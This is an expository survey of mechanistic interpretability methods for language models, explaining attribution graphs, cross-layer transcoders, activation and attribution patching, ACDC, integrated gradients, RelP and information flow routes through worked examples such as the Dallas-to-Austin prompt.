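# Automated Tracing of Information Flow in Language Models with Attribution Graphs

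## What is traced, and how it was first done by hand

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Mechanistic interpretability studies how such a network computes those probabilities. One of its tools is the attribution graph, a diagram of the computation behind a single prediction. The graph links the words of the prompt to the predicted word through the internal units that contributed, using arrows weighted by the size of each contribution. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced attribution graphs in their present form in March 2025. Its researchers computed the graphs with software but interpreted them by hand, which took an hour or two per prompt. Much of the work since then has tried to automate the interpretation.

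### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and circuit tracing relies on a way of describing them that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a learned vector for each one, the token's embedding. From then on every token position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. No layer overwrites the stream; to erase something, a later layer has to add its negative. For a model with n layers, the stream at the end is therefore a plain sum:

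x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Here e is the embedding, the a terms are the outputs of the attention layers, and the m terms are the outputs of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. To make its prediction, the model computes the dot product of the final stream at the last position with a learned vector u for each word in the vocabulary. This dot product is the word's logit, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities.

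Since x is a sum, the logit for "Austin" is also a sum, u·e + u·a₁ + u·m₁ and so on, with one term for each component. (Transformers also rescale the stream before reading it, but tracing methods hold the scale constant.) This additivity makes tracing feasible, but it gives only the direct contribution of each component. An early layer may matter mainly through how later layers use its output, and following those indirect routes requires looking inside the layers.

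An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to write back to the stream. The numbers in the middle are the model's neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

Attention layers move information between positions. The Dallas prompt needs them, because the model makes its prediction at the word "is" while "Dallas" and "capital" sit at earlier positions. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds to the stream at position i a weighted sum over the positions up to and including i:

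hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ, where A comes from a softmax over the scores xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

In this formula, the matrices W_Q and W_K, for "query" and "key", fix the weights A and so determine where the head attends; this is the QK circuit. The matrices W_V and W_O, for "value" and "output", determine what it copies from there; this is the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can run a model once, record every A, and then hold those weights fixed, which makes the attention layers linear and easy to trace. Anthropic's graphs use this method, so they don't show why a head attends where it does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph correctly shows information flowing from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model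 attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Some researchers trace neurons, the most obvious units, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron is active for a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns. This works because only a few of those concepts come up in any one passage.

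A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes an activation vector x from the model, computes a much longer list of numbers f = ReLU(W_enc x + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then approximates x as W_dec f. Training penalises both the approximation error and the activity in f, so almost all of f is zero on any given input. Each entry of f is a feature, which is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name. Anthropic's 2025 graphs take their features from a related network, the cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

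People infer a feature's name from the passages on which it is most active, and the name can fit loosely. One feature that Ameisen and colleagues counted as part of a small research model's representation of Michael Jordan responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Other features are narrower than the concept a reader has in mind. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word comes next.

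A circuit is a small part of the model's computation, made of units and the connections between them, that is said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers were finding circuits by hand well before attribution graphs existed. In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found pairs of attention heads that complete repeated sequences, the mechanism behind the "Aunt Sally" example. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out which attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, supply the indirect object "Mary" when a sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to".

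### Ablation, steering and patching

A circuit read off a diagram is a hypothesis. Researchers test it by changing something inside the model, usually with one of three operations, and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

Ablation sets a unit to zero or to its average value. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, for the capital of the state or country containing a given city. When they set the features for that state or country to zero, the probability of the right capital fell.

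Steering means scaling units up or down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers turned those features down and turned up a "green" feature taken from another poem, the model wrote a line ending in "green". The same change at any other token had no effect on the last word, which is good evidence that the model holds its plan at the line break.

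Patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. If one runs the model on a question about Oakland, copies some internal activation into a run on the question about Dallas, and gets California's capital, then whatever one copied carried the identity of the state. (The literature is not consistent here: the "constrained patching" of Ameisen and colleagues mostly multiplies features by a chosen factor, which is steering.)

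### The Dallas prompt

Later work most often uses an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds "Austin" to the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. The output is the same either way, so Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph, used software to prune the nodes and edges that mattered little to the output, and began reading what remained.

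The researchers first sorted features into groups, or supernodes, which took considerable judgement. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a "capital" group that includes four features most active on the exact word "capital", one that is also active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong, and one that responds to phrases for "capital" in several languages. These features differ in ways that might matter on another prompt, but they all seem to have the same role on this one. Similarly, the "Texas" group includes a feature active mainly on text about Texas law and government, although law and government are irrelevant to the question. Near the output, the researchers found features that are easier to characterise by the words they promote than by the text that activates them, and labelled these "say a capital" and "say Austin".

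Grouping the features reduces the graph to a short diagram. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin", and both also connect directly to the output. Some "Dallas" features connect straight to "Austin" features without passing through "Texas". The model therefore uses both two-step reasoning and something like a memorised association.

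The account so far describes the network of features that stands in for the model. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model itself works this way by steering each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced activity in "Texas" and "say Austin", hardly changed "say a capital", and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" reduced activity in "say a capital" and "say Austin", while "Texas" changed little. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

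The swap experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers built a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching structure, with California features in place of the Texas ones. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain unless the answer depended on an internal representation of the state, separate from that of the city. The researchers made other swaps of this kind, and those that substituted a place other than a US state needed a stronger intervention.

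The tests are more credible because the researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. However, their procedure holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, and within that range the direct effects on other features must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. By that standard, the output "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than any of the percentages for one group's effect on another.

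### The steps and what they cost

The manual procedure, once the software has produced a pruned graph, runs as follows.

1. For each feature, the researcher reads the passages on which it is most active, checks which tokens it promotes or suppresses, often looks at its neighbours in the graph, and writes a label.
2. The researcher groups features that play the same role on this prompt.
3. The researcher follows the strong connections between groups, often working backwards from the output, and settles on an account of the mechanism.
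4. The researcher suppresses, amplifies or swaps groups in the original model and compares the results with that account.

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Later papers repeat this as the time needed per graph; Patel and colleagues, for instance, put full annotation at one to two researcher-hours. But the original estimate covers only cases where the method works and excludes follow-up validation, which can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for a general audience, cites "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words. The graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, so the average time per understood prompt is longer than the time per graph.

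Even at one to two hours per prompt, tracing a thousand prompts would take one person half a working year to a full one. Scale matters because each graph covers only one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) describes graphs as "execution traces", meaning that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. That work also doesn't produce a complete reading of each graph. For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) counts 1,182 features in the graph at the paper's pruning threshold, while the public human-annotated version sorts 21 features into five groups.

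In 2025, software already computed and pruned the graphs, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that does this for popular open models. Labelling is the next easiest step to automate, since a language model can read example passages and propose a description of a feature. Ameisen and colleagues had such a labeller and sometimes started from its suggestions, but generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels could also be wrong. When the same team studied addition, they mistook a feature that detects a 6 and a 9 being added for one that detects a sum ending in 5, and noticed only because in arithmetic they could check the feature on every possible input.

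Grouping features took longer to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their output vectors and by their connections in the graph, but found no automatic method that covered the range of groupings they needed. By 2026 there were several candidate methods, including the clustering algorithm in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the rule-based system of Birardi and Paulo, and the pipeline of Patel and colleagues, which uses a language model to group features from their descriptions and costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

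Interventions are easy to run in bulk once someone has specified them. Birardi and Paulo, for example, ran 44,596 swaps like the Dallas-for-Oakland one. Tracing paths is harder to automate. A program can rank connections by strength, though many of the strongest belong to parts of the computation that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that activate when a prompt is about numbers. Someone still has to pick out the connections that explain the answer. The pipeline of Patel and colleagues skips this step. It groups features by their descriptions and ignores the connections between them.

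## How the influence of one component on another is measured

Every edge in a graph like the one for the Dallas prompt has a number for how strongly one component influences another. Researchers get this number in two broad ways. They can intervene on one component, run the model again and measure how much another component or the output changes. Or they can run the model normally and divide the result among the components that produced it, usually using gradients. An intervention measures what the model does when something changes, but it takes a separate run for each component or edge. Most methods that need less computation try to approximate the effect of an intervention, and small examples show where they go wrong.

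### Direct, indirect and total effects

In the Dallas graph, the "Texas" features affect the output both directly and through the "say Austin" features. If a researcher suppresses "Texas" and lets the rest of the model recompute, the change in the logit of "Austin" is the total effect. If the researcher instead holds "say Austin" and everything else in between at their original values, the change is the direct effect. The indirect effect is the part that passes through other components.

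A component's direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Suppose component B has the value 1, component A computes −2.9 × B, and the output is 3 × B + A. The direct effect of B is then 3, its indirect effect through A is −2.9, and its total effect is 0.1. The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total because this system is linear, but in a real network they do so only roughly.

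*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) points out that whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which components the researcher has made into nodes. If a graph has nodes for attention heads but none for MLP layers, one head's influence on another through an MLP counts as direct.

### Patching, and testing edges one by one

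Activation patching measures a total effect. It needs a prompt p, a contrasting prompt p′, and a metric L computed from the output, such as the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". For a component with activation v, the effect is

effect(v) = L(p, with v set to v(p′)) − L(p)

The researcher runs the model once on each prompt to record the activations and the original output, and then once more for every component. This quickly requires a lot of computation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons when the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens, with each unit counted separately at each position. Averaging over many pairs of prompts multiplies the number of runs.

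Path patching changes only a chosen route through the network, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains. To patch the edge from B to A, one changes B's contribution to A's input but not to any other component's. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum, so one can swap a single term. Kevin Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small. Each path needs its own run, and a deep model has far more paths than components.

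Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the complete graph of the model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the value each edge carries with the value from the contrasting prompt, and runs the model. It then compares the output probabilities with the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge and runs later tests on the reduced graph.

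One test case for ACDC was the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that ACDC requires a forward pass for every edge.

ACDC's results also depend heavily on its settings. It tends to miss attention heads that work against the right answer, because removing them doesn't worsen the score. In one task, changing the order in which the algorithm visited the edges changed the circuit it found. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with those from contrasting prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when they used zeros instead.

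### Estimating all the edges at once

The gradient ∂L/∂v is the rate at which the metric changes as v changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network, the same operation that drives training, gives this rate for every component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, multiplies the rate by the size of the change that patching would have made:

effect(v) ≈ (v(p′) − v(p)) · ∂L/∂v, with the gradient taken on prompt p

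Two forward passes and one backward pass are now enough to estimate the influence of every component in the model. The method makes a linear approximation of the model's behaviour at p and extrapolates it to p′.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges, scored them all and kept the highest-scoring ones. This method, called edge attribution patching, still needs only one backward pass because all the edges into a component share one gradient. The component's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so a small change in any edge has the same effect as an equal change in the sum. KL divergence can't be used as the metric because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero.

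The estimates are rough. Syed and colleagues compared them with the results of real patching on a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice the true effects. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from its original value to the contrasting one, the metric followed a curve that flattened out, so the linear estimate was too large. The worst cases they examined involved edges from the embeddings.

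Yet the method recovered known circuits about as well as ACDC or better. It only needs to rank the important edges near the top to choose which ones to keep. In the "Mary and John" task, only six edges outside the known circuit had an absolute score above 0.25.

Wrongly scoring a component near zero is worse than overestimating its influence, because later patching the edge can reveal an overestimate, but nobody will look again at a component that scored near zero. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these near-zero scores. One is saturated attention, where a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. A small change to the head's query or key then has almost no effect, although swapping in the query or key from another prompt could redirect its attention entirely. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of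 the model, which adds less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. In the example with B and A, if the estimate of the indirect effect is 3% too large, the estimated total becomes 3 − 2.987 = 0.013, about an eighth of the true 0.1. Kramár and colleagues reduce such cancellation by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute scores. In three of the worst misses that this corrected, the components had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two fit the explanation well. The third component had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between two indirect routes.

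Both groups recommend using gradients to make a shortlist and real interventions to check it. Syed and colleagues got better circuits by running ACDC on the edges the gradient method kept than by using gradients alone.

### Saturated outputs and integrated gradients

Even exact patching fails in some cases. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a network whose output is min(1, a + b). When a and b are both 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to zero leaves it at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The gradient is zero for both inputs because their sum is 2 and the output stops rising once the sum reaches 1. Attribution patching and one-at-a-time activation patching therefore both assign no effect to either input. ACDC would cut whichever edge it tested first, keep the other because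 removing it would now change the output, and return a circuit with half of the mechanism missing. The same would happen in a model with two routes to "Austin", each sufficient alone.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, avoids the flat region by averaging gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

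credit(xᵢ) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

With a baseline of a = b = 0, the path moves both inputs up together, and the output along it is min(1, 2α). Each input has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each gets a credit of ½. The credits add up to the full change in the output. This property, completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general. (It has nothing to do with the completeness of a circuit.)

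Each step along the path requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of steps at 20 to 300. Arora, Wu and colleagues used ten steps inside a language model in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

The attribution also depends on which values change along the path. If a rises from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1, the output does not change and a gets an attribution of zero. The original method interpolates the network's inputs, but researchers have adapted it in different ways to score internal components. A version by Michael Hanna and colleagues interpolates the model's input and records the gradients at internal components, while one by Samuel Marks and colleagues interpolates the internal activation itself. Arora and colleagues point out that these variants do not necessarily keep the guarantees of the original.

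Even when the credits add up, how they are divided can be a matter of convention. For min(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 3, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives all the credit to a. The Shapley value, a rule from cost-sharing theory that averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

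Edges that score well individually may not work together as a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that edges ranked independently with integrated gradients can end up disconnected from each other, and that in larger models, circuits built from these edges recovered far less of the model's accuracy than ACDC circuits of the same size.

### Relevance propagation and the half rule

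Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from 2015 that predates language models of this kind, starts with the output and hands it back through the network layer by layer. Each layer type has a rule for dividing what it receives among its inputs, and the rules aim to keep the total constant. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put this idea into the formula for attribution patching:

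credit(v) = (v(p′) − v(p)) · ρ(v)

The coefficient ρ(v) takes the place of the gradient. In practice it is still a gradient, but one computed while treating certain quantities as constants, fixed at their values for this prompt:

- the scale by which each normalisation layer divides the residual stream;
- the nonlinear factor in the MLP's activation function (the common SiLU function is x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1, and RelP freezes σ(x) but lets x vary);
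- the attention weights, as in Anthropic's graphs and with the same limitation.

Only the backward pass changes, so the forward pass gives the same output. The computation still requires two forward passes and one backward pass.

Even with these quantities frozen, most recent models still have one nonlinearity. Their MLP layers are gated, so each neuron's activation is the product of two values computed separately from the residual stream. If these values are g = 3 and u = 4, their product z is 12. The gradient of z with respect to g is 4, and multiplying it by g's value gives g a credit of 4 × 3 = 12. The same calculation also gives u a credit of 12. The two credits sum to 24, twice the value of z. The half rule halves the gradient wherever such a product occurs, so g and u get 6 each and the credits sum to 12.

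Arora and colleagues prove that the half rule restores completeness for gated MLPs, using one backward pass where integrated gradients needs many. Without the rule, credit doubles at each gated layer on a path, so a path through ten of them would get 1,024 times its correct value, and long paths would far outweigh short ones.

Setting g to zero takes z from 12 to 0, a change of 12, although g's credit is only 6. Setting u to zero has the same effect. The plain gradient predicts both changes correctly, but its credits add up to 24 instead of 12. Wherever components multiply, a method that divides a total among them will disagree with one that predicts the effect of removing each alone, even though both are correct.

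Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well RelP predicts the results of activation patching, using 100 pairs of "Mary and John" prompts and eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. GPT-2's MLPs have no gates, so this gain must come from RelP's changes to the backward pass other than the half rule. The gain was smaller for attention outputs.

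Freezing does not reliably solve saturation either. Suppose a single unit computes min(1, s), where s = a + b and a = b = 1. Its output is half its input, so freezing that ratio gives a and b a credit of ½ each. But a network can compute the same function as 1 − ReLU(1 − s). At s = 2 the ReLU is off, its frozen factor is zero, and all the credit goes to the constant 1. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to relevance propagation in general because it can give different attributions to two networks that always produce the same output. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same attributions.

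RelP can also score the edges between internal units, with the activation of the target unit in place of the metric. An ordinary backward pass would give the total effect of one neuron on another, including effects that pass through neurons in the layers between them. Arora and colleagues, who used RelP to find circuits made of the model's own neurons, blocked the gradient at those intermediate MLP layers to get the direct effect. The circuits they built from direct effects were more faithful. They then converted each edge into a share of the prediction. If a source supplies a quarter of a target neuron's activation, and the target has a credit of 2 towards the output, the edge gets a credit of 0.5.

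### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses neither patching nor gradients. Its graph has a node for each token's state after every attention block and every MLP block. The edges are the operations that produce one state from others. An attention edge brings in information from the same or an earlier position, an MLP edge adds the MLP's output, and a residual edge carries the old state forward.

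1. Run the model once on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Start at the final state of the token from which the model makes its prediction.
3. Write that state as a sum of the vectors that arrive along its edges, treating the attention weights as constants.
4. Give each vector a share of the importance according to how close it is to the sum.
5. Keep the edges whose share exceeds a threshold, move to the nodes at their other ends, and repeat until the trace reaches the input.

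For a state y = z₁ + z₂ + …, the closeness of zⱼ to y is max(‖y‖ − ‖zⱼ − y‖, 0), where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The share of zⱼ is its closeness divided by the total closeness of all the vectors in the sum. If z₁ = (3, 1) and z₂ = (1, 1), then y = (4, 2) and ‖y‖ = 6. The distances from y are 2 and 4, so the closeness values are 4 and 2, and the shares are two thirds and one third.

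A vector that points against the sum gets a share of zero, so the trace misses components that mainly cancel other contributions. The shares also measure how much each vector contributed to the state, whether or not that contribution affected the word the model predicted.

This second property explains much of the difference between the routes and circuits found by patching. On the "Mary and John" task, the routes contained most of the heads that patching had found, plus others that were active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita removed these general-purpose heads by subtracting the results for contrasting prompts. The whole calculation took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues had reported for ACDC.

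Because the method was fast and needed no prompt templates, Ferrando and Voita could apply it to ordinary text. They recorded the importance of every head and MLP layer in Meta's Llama 2-7B over 1,000 sentences from a web corpus. For function words such as prepositions, the pattern of important components was almost enough to identify the part of speech. The patterns for nouns and verbs were much more mixed. The patterns also depended strongly on whether a token began a word or continued one, and they depended more on the current token than on the next. Heads that copy information from the previous token and heads that join the fragments of a word were among the most important in their layers.

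In one cluster, 823 of 826 cases were the first full stop in a text. There the residual stream passed through most of the layers nearly unchanged, and for later tokens the position functioned like the marker that opens a text. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation such as "St. Thomas". In tests on code, arithmetic and other languages, some heads that hardly mattered on web text became the most important. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, but each also had a few of its own.

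These early results from tracing many prompts automatically describe which parts of the model were active more than what those parts computed. The method treats each MLP layer as a single block, so it cannot separate "Texas" from "say Austin". Anthropic's later graphs also trace backwards without a contrasting prompt, but they start from the logit of a particular word and divide the MLP layers into features. On a benchmark that Arora and colleagues report, information flow routes scored closer to a random choice of edges than to the gradient methods.

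### Pairs of prompts, and text that has none

The methods differ in what they compare the model's activations with, and this limits where one can use them.

| Method | Runs of the model | Usual comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | one forward pass per component | a second prompt |
| Path patching | one forward pass per path | a second prompt |
| ACDC | one forward pass per edge | a second prompt |
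| Attribution patching, by component or edge | two forward, one backward | a second prompt |
| Integrated gradients | one forward and one backward per step | a second prompt or zero |
| RelP | two forward, one backward | a second prompt or zero |
| Information flow routes | one forward | none |

Comparing two prompts isolates what differs between them by cancelling whatever they share. In the Dallas and Oakland prompts, the word "capital" comes before the name of the city. Attention can't use later tokens, so every activation at "capital" is identical in the two runs. The difference v(p′) − v(p) is therefore zero, and so is the score of every feature at that position. The comparison helps find where the model represents the city and the state, but it misses the role of the word "capital", without which the model couldn't answer "Austin". Finding that part of the circuit requires another pair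 of prompts, perhaps with "largest city" in place of "capital".

The choice of prompt pair can be contentious. For the "1517 to 15" task, Hanna, Liu and Variengien used contrasting prompts in which the first year ends in 01. Ferrando and Voita objected that such a prompt still requires the model to pick a larger number, and they found that the heads important to the task were just as active on it. When they used a year ending in 00, those heads became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile, but their evidence does not fully support this, because patching responds to the information a head carries as well as to whether the head is active. A head that copies the year is equally active with 17 and with 01, yet swapping one for the other changes the answer. The experiment does show that a head's importance for a task can be defined only relative to a particular contrasting prompt.

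Naming an alternative is easy with templates, but in a paragraph from a real conversation it may be unclear which word to change, and a replacement with a different number of tokens shifts every later token out of alignment. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP only on prepared pairs with single-word answers, and they list free-form text without a known counterpart as future work.

A zero baseline removes the need for a partner prompt. The credit becomes v(p) · ρ(v), the unit's activation times its coefficient. Arora and colleagues tried this on sentences where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, and again found small groups of neurons that accounted for most of the behaviour. Their metric compared the right verb form with the wrong one, so the test still partly relied on prepared contrasts. For their study of state capitals, they used the sum of the five largest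 logits, which can be computed for any prompt.

When the baseline is zero instead of a paired prompt, the activity that two prompts would share does not cancel out. The scores then include components that the model needs for any English sentence, and someone has to separate these from the components that explain the answer. A zero baseline also suits some units better than others. Features from a sparse network are zero on most inputs, so setting one to zero means that a concept is absent. Setting a residual-stream vector to zero, however, puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal operation.

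## The attribution graph of a single prompt

Gradient methods have trouble with saturation and cancellation because a transformer is not linear. Anthropic's attribution graphs avoid this problem by using a modified network. Researchers first train a substitute for the MLP layers, made of sparse features, and then freeze the remaining nonlinearities at their values for one prompt. In the resulting network, one feature influences another only through additions and fixed multiplications, so a program can compute the influence exactly. However, the graph describes the modified network, which may not work the way the original model does.

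### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector and tries to return the same vector. A transcoder takes the vector x that enters an MLP layer and tries to predict the vector y that comes out:

f = σ(W_enc x + b), ŷ = W_dec f + b′

The function σ sets most entries to zero, and each entry of f is a feature. A feature's row in W_enc is its encoder vector, the direction in the residual stream that activates it. Its column in W_dec is its decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. This form suits tracing because the only nonlinearity is σ, which acts on each feature separately. (Some transcoders use a σ that keeps only the k largest entries, which couples the features slightly.)

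A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features in every layer, and each feature has one decoder for its own layer and another for every later layer. Write E(ℓ) for the encoder matrix of layer ℓ and D(k→ℓ) for the decoder matrix from layer k to layer ℓ. Ameisen and colleagues then define the features a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP outputs ŷ(ℓ) as

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

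JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

The extra decoders reduce repetition among features. In many models the residual stream grows steadily from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying old information to keep it from being overwhelmed by newer information. Per-layer transcoders then represent the same concept with a similar feature in each of several successive layers. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) names these duplicates as one reason why graphs grow too large to read. A CLT can represent the whole series with one feature, but for a model with n layers it needs about n/2 times as many decoder weights as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

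Training minimises the sum of two terms:

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² over all layers + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ) over all features

The first term is the prediction error. In the second, aᵢ is a feature's activation, dᵢ is all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the easiest way to lower the penalty is to use fewer features. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate.

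For their 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features. The largest had 88 features active on an average token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its error was still 21.7%. By this measure, it did not capture more than a fifth of what the production model's MLP layers did.

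Training a CLT takes more compute than producing any single graph, but researchers only have to do it once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. They estimate 3,844 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. Draye and colleagues trained about a million features for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. They had to compress the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4.

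### Two replacement models

The replacement model uses the CLT's prediction in place of every MLP output, while attention and normalisation run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on short passages where the 18-layer model predicts the next word correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest words. With the largest CLT, the replacement model predicted the same top word as the original in half of the cases. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 small with 590,000 features, although the words in the two tests may not be equally hard.

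One reason for the mismatches is that errors build up. Researchers train the CLT on streams from the original model, but in the replacement model, layer 10 receives a stream that the imperfect predictions of earlier layers have already changed. A network that gives a different answer half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so for each prompt researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its activations, and make three changes to the replacement model:

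1. They fix every attention weight at its recorded value.
2. They fix the scale by which each normalisation layer divides the stream.
3. At every layer and token position, they add the error y − ŷ to the CLT's prediction, as a constant.

The local replacement model now has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt, because ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y. This is true however bad the transcoder is. Even if no features were active, the error terms would supply every MLP output and the logits would still match, but the graph would explain nothing.

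The two networks can also respond differently to an intervention. Suppose an MLP computes y = x² and the transcoder predicts ŷ = 2x. At x = 3, the transcoder predicts 6, and adding an error term of 3 gives the correct output of 9. If an intervention raises x to 4, the MLP's output becomes 16, but the local replacement model gives 8 + 3 = 11 because the error term stays at 3. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

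Even a transcoder that matches the model's outputs perfectly may compute them through different steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", in graphs built from per-layer transcoders, "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other through the layers. In the CLT graph, "Copenhagen" features in layer 1 write directly to all the later layers, without this back-and-forth. If the model does work by mutual reinforcement, the CLT reproduces its activations by a shortcut the model doesn't take. Mechanistic faithfulness, which is Ameisen and colleagues' term for whether the transcoder and the model share a mechanism, should therefore be tested by perturbing both and comparing the results.

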